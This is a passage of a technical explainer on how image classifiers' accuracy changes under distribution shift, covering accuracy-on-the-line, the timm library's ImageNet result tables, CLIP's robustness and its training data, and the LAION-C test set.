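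Now suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by a and the spread of the clouds by c, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to a boundary chosen without knowledge of it. The random movement then has hardly any effect on accuracy, and only the two multipliers remain:

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (a ÷ c) × probit(standard accuracy)

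Every such classifier is therefore close to the same line, and its distance from the line shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. If a is 0.7 and c is 1, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy should get about 81.5% on the shifted data.

Under the same argument, the line can also break in several ways. If someone chooses the shift after seeing the models, its direction is no longer random. This happens in adversarial attacks, and in effect it happened when the images for ImageNet-A were selected. A model may also have learned about the shift from additional training data, which could put it above the line. Finally, the shift may change the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Ordinary Gaussian noise can do this because it changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar.

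Miller and colleagues tested the last possibility by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters. However, real photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds, and the theory does not explain why fog gives such a straight line.

### Misleading cues and broken lines

Later researchers looked for shifts under which better standard accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases outside artificial examples. (ID and OOD, for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, are the usual abbreviations for standard and shifted data.)

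Many of the proposed explanations involve spurious correlations, which are cues that help on the training data but fail elsewhere. If most strawberries in the training photographs lie on white plates, a network can gain accuracy by detecting plates. A network that relied more on plates would do better on the standard test but worse on a shifted test where the plates hold cake and the strawberries are in a field.

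*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations can bend the line relating standard and shifted accuracy into a moon shape. This also affects a method from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) for estimating shifted accuracy without labels. The method measures how often two networks give the same answer on standard images, and how often they do on shifted ones. When the accuracies of many networks lie on a line, so does their agreement, and a tester can use it to predict shifted accuracy. With spurious correlations, agreement formed its own moon shape above the one for accuracy, so estimates based on it could be too high.

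Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels can reverse the relationship between standard and shifted accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, standard and shifted accuracy rose together. They then added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained networks to memorise every training label, including the wrong ones. Among these networks, those with higher standard accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Among networks that had not fully memorised the labels, the relationship was still positive but weaker.

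For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the risk of error under a shift grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses and the weight it gives them. Memorising wrong labels encourages a model to use such features, since the relevant ones can't explain a wrong label. In their simulations, more data increased error under the shift because the same noise rate produced more wrong labels to memorise. Their satellite experiment used an extreme amount of label noise, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how common reversals are.

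Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular test sets with good fits do not include shifts that make misleading cues fail, so the fits are not evidence that spurious correlations are rare in practice. They derive the conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on these cues, and show that the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had a line. If they are right, high effective robustness on one of those datasets is no evidence that a model ignores misleading cues. They recommend looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

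*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a shift of this kind, in which the relationship between the label and the source of the data changes. It scores models by their accuracy on the group of examples where they do worst. Across five training runs, a model's score on the standard data did not predict its score on the shifted data, but the strength of the shift did so well. However, the runs differed only in their random starting points, so they cover a narrow range of models, and a wider range might still show a trend.

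A line for a whole test set can also hide the opposite trend in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program they wrote, OODSelect, to search shifted test sets for images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse. In some sets, these images made up more than half of the total. Subsets this large are hard to dismiss as a few odd photographs, even though a search designed to find exceptions will usually find some, and the researchers report that the images share recognisable themes. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they also took care to separate these failures from images that are merely difficult to classify. A developer who trusts the line for the full set and picks the model with the best standard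 accuracy could therefore pick one of the worst for the images in such a subset.

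## The timm library's result tables

Fitting a baseline curve requires results from many models, more than most people who need a classifier will run themselves. They can instead look up scores in the tables of timm, a library of image models that Ross Wightman created and maintains. The library is widely used, with about 35,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and about 5,000 forks (copies made for further development), according to Ecosyste.ms.

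Wightman tests the library's classifiers on the ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four shifted test sets. Someone choosing between two networks can therefore compare their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images without running either network.

### The validation script and the six result files

The scores come from the script validate.py. In an example from Hugging Face, the user runs it with a single command that gives the model's name and the folder of validation images. The script loads the published weights, classifies every image and reports the accuracy. It can also evaluate many models in one run.

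Wightman describes the results in *Validation and Benchmark Results*. There is one file for the ordinary validation images and one for each of five other tests:

| Test | Images | Clean score used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 photographs | n/a |
| Real Labels | the same 50,000 photographs with new labels | all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 photographs | all 1,000 classes |
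| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 sketches | all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs | ImageNet-A's 200 classes |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions | ImageNet-R's 200 classes |

Real Labels involves no distribution shift, because the photographs stay the same. Its new labels are meant to correct mistakes in the original ones.

The files cover every model in the library that has published weights and a final layer for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each of the five other tests, they also give the change in each model's top-1 and top-5 accuracy from the clean score, and the change in its rank.

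If shifted accuracy followed standard accuracy exactly, every model would keep its rank. A large change in rank therefore suggests that a model is above or below the usual trend. But rank change is a cruder measure than effective robustness, because it depends on how many other models have similar scores. In Hugging Face's *Results*, an older table of Wightman's own models includes eight networks within 0.6 points of each other on ordinary photographs. The best of them could fall seven places by losing 0.6 points more than the others. Where scores are further apart, the same loss might not change a model's rank.

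The change in accuracy doesn't account for a model's starting accuracy, but readers can correct for this by fitting a baseline curve to the scores in the files. They first have to decide which models count as ordinary. The part of a model's name after the dot helps with this because it describes the training. For example, "resnet50d.ra4_e3600_r224_in1k" was trained only on the usual ImageNet set, whereas "in12k_ft_in1k" means the network was first trained on a larger set of about 12,000 classes.

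Separate files list each model's pretraining data and technique. Wightman would like to add the image alterations used in training, but expects this information to be hard to find consistently. Taori and colleagues separated standard models from those that use a robustness method, which a reader can't easily do here without that information.

None of the files covers corruptions or ObjectNet. Wightman's changelog in *PyTorch Image Models*, which runs to November 2026, lists no new test set. ImageNet-C would take a lot of computation to add. It needs about 25 times as many predictions from each model as the existing tests, which need 147,500 because Real Labels can reuse the predictions for the ordinary photographs. ImageNet-C's saved images are also only 224 pixels wide, and many of timm's models take larger ones.

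### The 200-class rule

On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, a model's predictions are limited to the 200 classes in each test set. Its clean score comes from the validation photographs of the same classes, much as in the testbed's class subsets. The two sets have different classes, so Wightman publishes a separate file of clean scores for each.

The drops on these two sets therefore use a different clean score as their baseline than the drops on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Using the clean score from the main ImageNet file would understate the drop on ImageNet-R.

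### A score of 0.08% on ImageNet-A

One timm user ran the validation script on resnet50d, a variant of ResNet-50, and got the expected accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, it scored 0.08%, far below its listed result. DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, scored 0.16% instead of the listed 7.213%. The user had unpacked the ImageNet-A download without changing it, which produced 200 folders, one for each class.

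The problem was a mismatch in class numbers. Software that reads images from folders usually numbers the folders in alphabetical order, here from 0 to 199. But the network's outputs use ImageNet's numbers, from 0 to 999. ImageNet-A's first folder contains stingrays, so the script labelled those photographs 0. In ImageNet's numbering, stingrays are class 6, and class 0 is the tench, a freshwater fish. If the network recognised a stingray, it output 6, and the script counted this as a mistake.

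The same thing happened in every folder. The folders are in the same order as ImageNet's classes, but ImageNet-A starts at class 6, so each class's ImageNet number is at least 6 higher than its folder number, and a correct prediction could never match the label. The scores of 0.08% and 0.16% represent 6 and 12 matches among the 7,500 photographs. In each case, the network had named the wrong object, and that object's number happened to match the folder's. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would produce seven or eight such matches.

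The same kind of error can occur with ordinary photographs, where it is easier to notice. In a fast.ai forum thread, *Validating pretrained models (available in torchvision) on Imagenet validation set*, a user reported that AlexNet and ResNet-50 each classified only about 50 of 50,000 images correctly. The user recognised that this was no better than guessing and suspected that the networks used a different label order.

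A score near zero looks plausible on ImageNet-A. In his description of the set, Wightman tells readers to expect 0% from a typical ResNet-50. A researcher who tested a new model without published scores for comparison could easily mistake a labelling error for a lack of robustness.

Other software includes the conversion. Apple's loading code, *imagenet a*, translates each folder number into the ImageNet number, and TensorFlow distributes a copy of the set with labels from 0 to 999. For timm, Wightman provides lists of class numbers. These lists moved from the results folder into the library itself in early 2023, according to *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*.

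With such a list, a tester can keep only the network's scores for the 200 classes, in the same order as the folders. Stingray then comes first among both the labels and the scores, so this step corrects the numbering and applies the 200-class rule. Translating only the labels would correct the numbering but leave the other 800 classes as possible answers, which could make the accuracy lower than the figure in timm's table.

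### Each model at its own image size

Like RobustBench and the testbed, timm lets each model's developers choose the preprocessing. Every set of weights comes with stored settings, and the result files record the image size, crop and interpolation (the method for calculating new pixels when resizing). Most models use bicubic interpolation, but some use the simpler bilinear kind.

Hugging Face stores these settings for EVA-02 Large, a transformer: an input size of 448 by 448 pixels, bicubic interpolation, a centre crop with a fraction of 1.0, and values for scaling the colours. The crop fraction is the share of the resized picture's shorter side that the crop keeps. At 224 pixels and a fraction of 0.875, the script resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. At a fraction of 1.0, it keeps the largest central square.

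The size used for testing may also differ from the one used for training. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*, developers trained that network on images of 224 pixels but test it at 288. Larger test images often raise accuracy, as two networks in Hugging Face's *Changelog* show. Wightman trained both with similar recipes and tested each at two sizes:

| Network | At its training size | At 288 pixels |
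|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 80.95% (224 pixels) | 81.84% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 80.41% (240 pixels) | 81.44% |

ResNet-50-D is ahead when both networks run at their training size and when both run at 288 pixels. But with the same weights, a table that listed ResNet-50-D at 224 pixels and EfficientNet-B1 at 288 would show EfficientNet-B1 ahead by half a point.

Changing the image size often means changing the crop too. Wightman tested a tiny EfficientNet at 160 pixels with a crop fraction of 0.875 and at 192 pixels with a fraction of 1.0, and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.2%. At the smaller setting, the script resizes the photograph's shorter side to about 183 pixels before cropping, so objects appear only about 5% larger at 192. The larger input also includes the edges that the smaller crop removes, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

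For someone who wants to use a published model as it is, testing each model at its own settings is fairer than testing them all at the standard 224 pixels. A network trained on large images may do badly on small ones, and some networks, such as EVA-02 Large, have a fixed input size and would have to be modified to run at 224 pixels.

Testing each network with its own settings, such as image size, makes it hard to tell whether an architecture or a training method makes networks more robust. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has four times as many pixels as one of 224 by 224. EVA-02 Large divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so at the larger size it processes 1,024 squares instead of 256. If it beats a 224-pixel network on sketches, the reason could be its architecture, its training or the extra detail in the images.

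Djolonga and colleagues' tests at several input sizes suggest that two models' scores in timm's ImageNet-A file may also differ partly because one model's usual input size suits those photographs better.

The most accurate models also tend to use large images. In the comparison table of Hugging Face's *Model card for eva02_base_patch14_448.mim_in22k_ft_in22k*, the first three models are two versions of EVA-02 Large, with standard accuracies of 90.05% and 89.95% at 448 pixels, and a larger EVA network, with 89.79% at 560 pixels. All three were trained on more than the usual ImageNet set, so they differ from an ordinary ResNet-50 in architecture, training data and image size.

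A reader can avoid much of this by comparing models with the same settings. The changelog lists twelve transformers from Naver, all trained on the usual ImageNet set and tested at 224 pixels. They come in three sizes, each with four methods of encoding where a square lies in the image. Within each size, the four standard accuracies differ by less than 0.25 points, whereas the large networks are about 3.6 points more accurate than the small ones. Image size and training data can't explain either difference. If no such group exists, the reader can run the validation script on two models at the same image size, provided both support it.

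### Validation images as a basis for choosing models

Wightman warns that the ImageNet validation set "is not a true test set", because developers also use it to choose models during training. He asks whether anyone has the labels for the competition's official test images now that the competition is over.

A typical training run measures accuracy on the 50,000 validation images after each pass through the training data and keeps the version of the network that scores highest. Some versions score well partly by luck, and this selection favours them. The same thing happens when developers compare many training recipes. In October 2026 Wightman added a script to timm that automatically searches over training settings, which makes it easier to compare many runs.

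If nobody used the shifted test sets to choose the model, luck in that choice mostly raises its standard accuracy, so the drop in accuracy looks slightly larger than it should. Real Labels and the 200-class clean scores don't solve this problem because they use photographs from the standard test set.

The effect should be small for a single choice between a few versions. At 80% accuracy, a score on 50,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 points. The effect could matter when two models are a few tenths of a point apart, but it can't account for the much larger drop on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of tuning models to the validation images had not caused that drop.

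### What the timm leaderboard averages

In August 2024 Wightman started a searchable leaderboard for timm on Hugging Face. Its code, as of May 2025, combines the six result files with measurements of speed. By default, it ranks models by this average:

average = (ImageNet + Real Labels + ImageNetV2 + ImageNet-Sketch + ImageNet-R) ÷ 5

Each term is a top-1 accuracy. ImageNet-A has its own column but does not count towards the average.

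Two of the five terms come from the same ordinary photographs, so those photographs determine 40% of the score. A model that gains 1 point on both ImageNet and Real Labels raises its score as much as one that gains 2 points on ImageNet-R. The leaderboard is therefore mainly useful for finding a good general model, not for ranking models by robustness.

The code also drops the figures for changes in accuracy and rank that the result files contain. It doesn't load the clean scores for the 200-class sets, so a user who wants to know how much accuracy a model loses on ImageNet-R has to go back to the files. The leaderboard shows each model's image size but not its crop or interpolation, which makes it harder to find models with matching settings.

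Missing results can distort the average further. The program matches the files by model name, image size, crop and interpolation, and averages whatever scores are available. If a model had results for ordinary photographs but none for sketches or renditions, its average would be too high because it would include only the easier tests.

The speed measurements help with the problem of image size. Hugging Face's default chart plots average accuracy against the number of images a model can process per second on a particular graphics card. Larger images usually slow a model down, so a user can see whether a gain in accuracy comes with a loss of speed.

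### The refresh of October 2025

Wightman updated the files for ordinary and shifted images on 31 October 2025, adding a few models and checking the results across several versions of timm and PyTorch. RobustBench's maintainers had found that scores can vary slightly with the software version, so this check makes it less likely that a listed score depends on one installation.

The changelog lists no later update to these files as of 3 November 2026, although Wightman added new speed measurements in January 2026. In September 2026 he corrected calculations in the library that could alter the output of some models at reduced numerical precision. Changes in October fixed the interpolation used when cropping test images to a non-square shape, and a fault that changed the output of some Swin transformers. These corrections probably leave most scores unchanged, but someone who reruns an affected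 model with the newest version may not get exactly the listed result.

New models have also arrived since the refresh. CSPNeXt, for example, joined the library in October 2026 with weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the 2025 files don't include it. Readers can measure its accuracy under distribution shift by running the validation script with the right class numbers for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

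## Testing models trained on web images

RobustBench, the testbed and timm are built for classifiers that compute one score for each ImageNet class. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet, and it has no fixed list of classes. A tester has to describe the classes in words, which adds choices that did not need to be standardized for the older tools. Sketches and blurry photographs are rare in ImageNet, but a web-trained model may have learned from millions of them, so test sets of such images may not measure distribution shift for that model.

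### Classifying an image with text

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together so that an image and its own text produce similar lists, while mismatched pairs produce different ones. Classifying a photograph of a strawberry then takes four steps:

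1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a strawberry."
2. Run the text network on every sentence.
3. Run the image network on the photograph.
4. Predict the class whose sentence has the list most similar to the photograph's.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. The tester computes the lists for the sentences once and reuses them for every image, so they replace the final layer of an ordinary classifier. Testing on a subset of classes is easy. For ImageNet-R, for example, the tester leaves out the 800 classes absent from the dataset.

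Zero-shot classification requires no labelled examples from the dataset being tested. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of the ImageNet validation images correctly this way, about as many as the original ResNet-50. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so the score is not completely free of tuning.

### Class names and prompt templates

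Class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a machine and another for the bird, and a text network that receives only the word "crane" produces the same output for both. Some datasets identify their classes only by number, so a tester has to find names for them first.

The wording around the class name also affects accuracy. A prompt template is a sentence with a gap for the name. Web captions are usually longer than one word, and putting each name into "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Radford and colleagues then used 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaged the resulting lists of numbers for each class, which added another 3.5 points. The same model's accuracy can therefore differ by almost 5 points depending on the text, which is more than the gap between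 the small and large Naver transformers in timm's results.

Class names can matter even more when a test set's categories differ from ImageNet's. The YTBB-Robust video frames include the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so Taori and colleagues had to combine ImageNet classifiers' scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. The table compares CLIP's results using text prompts with those of the same image network using a final layer that Radford and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

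| Test set | Text prompts (%) | Final layer trained on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 95.2 | 68.7 |

On the YTBB-Robust anchors the gap is 26.5 points. When both versions used ImageNet's classes, training the final layer made no significant difference there, so nearly all of the gap comes from the class names. On ObjectNet, the set's own class names account for 2.3 of the 6.1 points. Comparisons between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier on these sets therefore depend on which class names the tester used.

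Shared software removes much of this variation. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, includes fixed class names and templates for ImageNet, and CLIP Benchmark includes them for many datasets. Every model therefore receives the same text. DataComp, a competition where participants choose training images for CLIP, also fixes the training code and the evaluation. Fixed text makes scores comparable, although the templates may suit some models better than others.

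DataComp's results include a single average over ImageNet shifts. Such an average is convenient for ranking training sets, but it measures accuracy under shift rather than effective robustness, and it can hide individual test sets where the ranking is reversed. For example, over the five sets from ImageNetV2 to ImageNet-Sketch in the table, CLIP averages 73.7% with text prompts and 71.8% with the trained layer, but the trained layer is 5.8 points better on ImageNetV2, the set most similar to ImageNet.

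### CLIP's high effective robustness

CLIP's accuracy fell 6 points from the ImageNet validation set to ImageNetV2, about half the usual drop. Radford and colleagues found that all their CLIP models had high effective robustness, meaning their accuracy under shift was well above the baseline curve. The best model closed about 75% of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found gains of at most about 2 points on ImageNetV2 among accurate models.

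Most of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues trained a final layer on ImageNet. Standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. A final layer trained on 16 labelled images per class matched the text prompts on ordinary photographs but was already less robust. The training method, the data and the use of text had all changed at once, so the result did not show which of them made CLIP robust.

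### Tracing the advantage to the training images

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, the kind of images, text used during training, prompts used during testing, and CLIP's way of learning from matching image-text pairs. Earlier experiments with subsets of a training set had ruled out the number of images.

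They tested more than a hundred prompt variants on one trained CLIP model. They changed the class names, used up to four synonyms per class and 80 templates, and surrounded the names with random words. Accuracy changed substantially. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

The invented baseline curve from the discussion of effective robustness shows how this can happen. An ordinary model with a standard accuracy of 76% gets 63.5% under the shift, exactly as the curve predicts. If random guesses replaced half of its answers, the two accuracies would fall to about 38% and 32%. The curve predicts only 25% under the shift for a model with a standard accuracy of 38%, so the model's effective robustness would be almost 7 points. A change of prompt that raises effective robustness is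 therefore not an improvement if it lowers both accuracies.

To study the role of text in training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text as captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with their class labels. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's own text network, already trained on 400 million captions, made the new model more accurate but did not increase its robustness relative to its accuracy.

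Fang and colleagues then kept the web images and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set lie above the ImageNet curve. They trained a network on the images alone by teaching it to match differently altered copies of the same image. To turn it into a classifier, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images.

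| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The network without a language model had nearly the same effective robustness as CLIP. Networks trained on ImageNet to match altered copies of images had little or no effective robustness, so that training method did not explain the result either. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of training images mattered most, and that text mainly helped by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them by hand.

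The experiments are good evidence against text as the direct cause of CLIP's robustness, but they don't show which property of the web images helps. The YFCC models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause as an open question.

### A baseline fitted on two kinds of ordinary images

If the training images explain CLIP's advantage, measuring standard accuracy on ImageNet alone may bias the comparison against models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet validation set comes from the same source as their training data, but CLIP's training data comes from elsewhere. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of standard test can reverse the result of the comparison.

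One study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2 than the ImageNet models, so they seemed more robust. At a given accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher. In both cases, the models that seemed more robust were those whose training data did not match the unshifted test.

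Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two standard accuracies at once:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ImageNet) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on the web dataset) + b

The baseline is a plane instead of a line, with w₁, w₂ and b estimated from many trained models. Web datasets have captions but no class labels, so labelled test images were produced by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

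One comparison used 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on 15 million images from LAION (a public collection of captioned web images), and 56 on mixtures of the two. Training on smaller portions of each set produced models with a wide range of accuracies. The comparison left out ImageNet-A because of the bend in its plot. R² is calculated over all 107 models, and ρ is the average effective robustness of the 14 LAION models.

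| Shifted test | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | ρ, ImageNet only | ρ, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Across the four tests, the LAION models' average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. In a similar comparison, the YFCC models' fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The LAION models' original advantage over ImageNet models was larger than 5.96 points, because the baseline here includes the web-trained models and the ImageNet models averaged −5.05 against it.

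A plane always fits at least as well as a line, but the rise in R² from 0.216 to 0.982 is far more than one extra parameter would normally produce. The plane also made good predictions for downloaded OpenCLIP models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness was 22.6 points measured against the line and 1.3 measured against the plane, although they remained 7.5 points above the plane's prediction on ImageNet-R.

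Under the new baseline, accuracy on other web images largely predicts how well CLIP classifies sketches. That could mean CLIP handles unfamiliar images no better than other models, or that sketches are familiar to it. In either case, CLIP is just as accurate on sketches as before and still useful to someone who needs to classify them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted tests may be less of a shift for web-trained models. Their method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be applied to the original CLIP, whose training images OpenAI has kept private.

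### Copies of test images in the training data

Web collections are large enough to contain the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 datasets. They found none for nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. They compared accuracy on copied and uncopied images and estimated that the overlap rarely raised a dataset's score by more than 0.1 points, and never by more than 0.6. They could not check how many copies their search had missed among 400 million images.

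A very similar sketch of the same object in the training data could help a model almost as much as an exact copy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied LAION-400M, a public collection of training images that they could search. They found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model correctly classified about 35% of sketches when LAION had nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a copy.

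Common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent online, so this relationship doesn't prove that the similar images cause the high scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images from LAION and retrained CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the test image. The remaining collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

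Deleting 8.3 million images in this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch if it followed the ImageNet baseline curve, so CLIP still had an advantage of about 30 points. Near copies therefore explain some of its success on sketches, but not most of it.

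### Training CLIP without drawings

The deletions left many drawings in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, chairs and boats. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general and combine this with what it had learned from photographs of dogs.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all renditions from LAION. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, mainly by whether they kept fine texture. They trained classifiers to sort a version of LAION with about 200 million images, and accepted only confident decisions, which were right 98% of the time on their validation images. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's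 training set. After the deletions from the 2023 study, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions.

The sorting produced a set of 57 million photographs and another of 16 million renditions. The team trained CLIP models of the same design on 57 million images each. They also removed wrongly placed pictures from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy over several cleaned test sets of photographs and of renditions.

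| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The random sample also differs from the photograph-only set in its ambiguous images, so comparing those two models alone would not fully establish that the missing renditions caused the loss. The mixed set shows that they did, because replacing 13 million photographs with renditions was enough to restore the accuracy. The ratio between the accuracies of the photograph-only and random-sample models hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which suggests that the result would hold for larger sets.

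These findings contradict the more optimistic interpretation of the 2023 experiment. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depend largely on training on other renditions. But on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's advantage on photographs.

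### LAION-C, a test with distortions rare on the web

Blur, noise and JPEG compression are also common online, so ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Their replacement, *LAION-C*, uses six distortions, each at five severities, that are so artificial that even web collections should contain few examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over the severities, and the best human and best model can differ from row to row.

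| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best human (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | strips shift sideways and colours separate | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | short coloured lines replace the picture | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | circles, squares and stars cover it | 40.4 | 81.0 |
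| Stickers | small patches of other photographs cover it | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The test uses 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool. Applying six distortions at five severities to each photograph gives 131,040 images. The broad classes allow a comparison with human vision, because people could not reliably choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of the 58 models were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, some first trained on web data. Li and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes within each broad class, so a class with many subclasses had no advantage. They instead gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general AI models from 2024, a prompt that described the 16 classes.

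The best model, a large EVA transformer, averaged 67.5%, and a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%. The 19 human participants, who made 11,400 decisions in a darkened laboratory, averaged 47.0%. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. Taking the best person for each distortion gives 55.2%, but no single participant achieved this, since each saw only two of the six distortions. More viewing time might have raised the human scores.

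Li and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. Models classify LAION-C less accurately, even when ImageNet-C is limited to the same 16 classes. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's internal features in two image collections. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Neither result is conclusive alone, because a distortion can make an image harder by destroying information, and the distance also reflects differences in what the pictures show.

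To check that the images still contain enough information to be classified, the team trained one large transformer on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so most of those pictures can be classified. At the highest severity of stickers it reached 14.3%, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. The paper is inconsistent about the model's accuracy on geometric shapes before the extra training. It gives 64.4% in one place, but its results for the separate severities average about 12%.

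Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C separates models better than older test sets do. They report a standard deviation of about 27% for nine models pretrained on LAION's two-billion-image collection, compared with an average of about 10% on the older sets. But four LAION-trained models in the main results have overall scores between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The 27% figure probably includes differences between severities, which most of the older sets don't have, so it is weak evidence that LAION-C separates models better.

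The two tests rank models differently, which is a stronger reason to use both. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changed order between the tests.

### Artificial distortions or realistic ones

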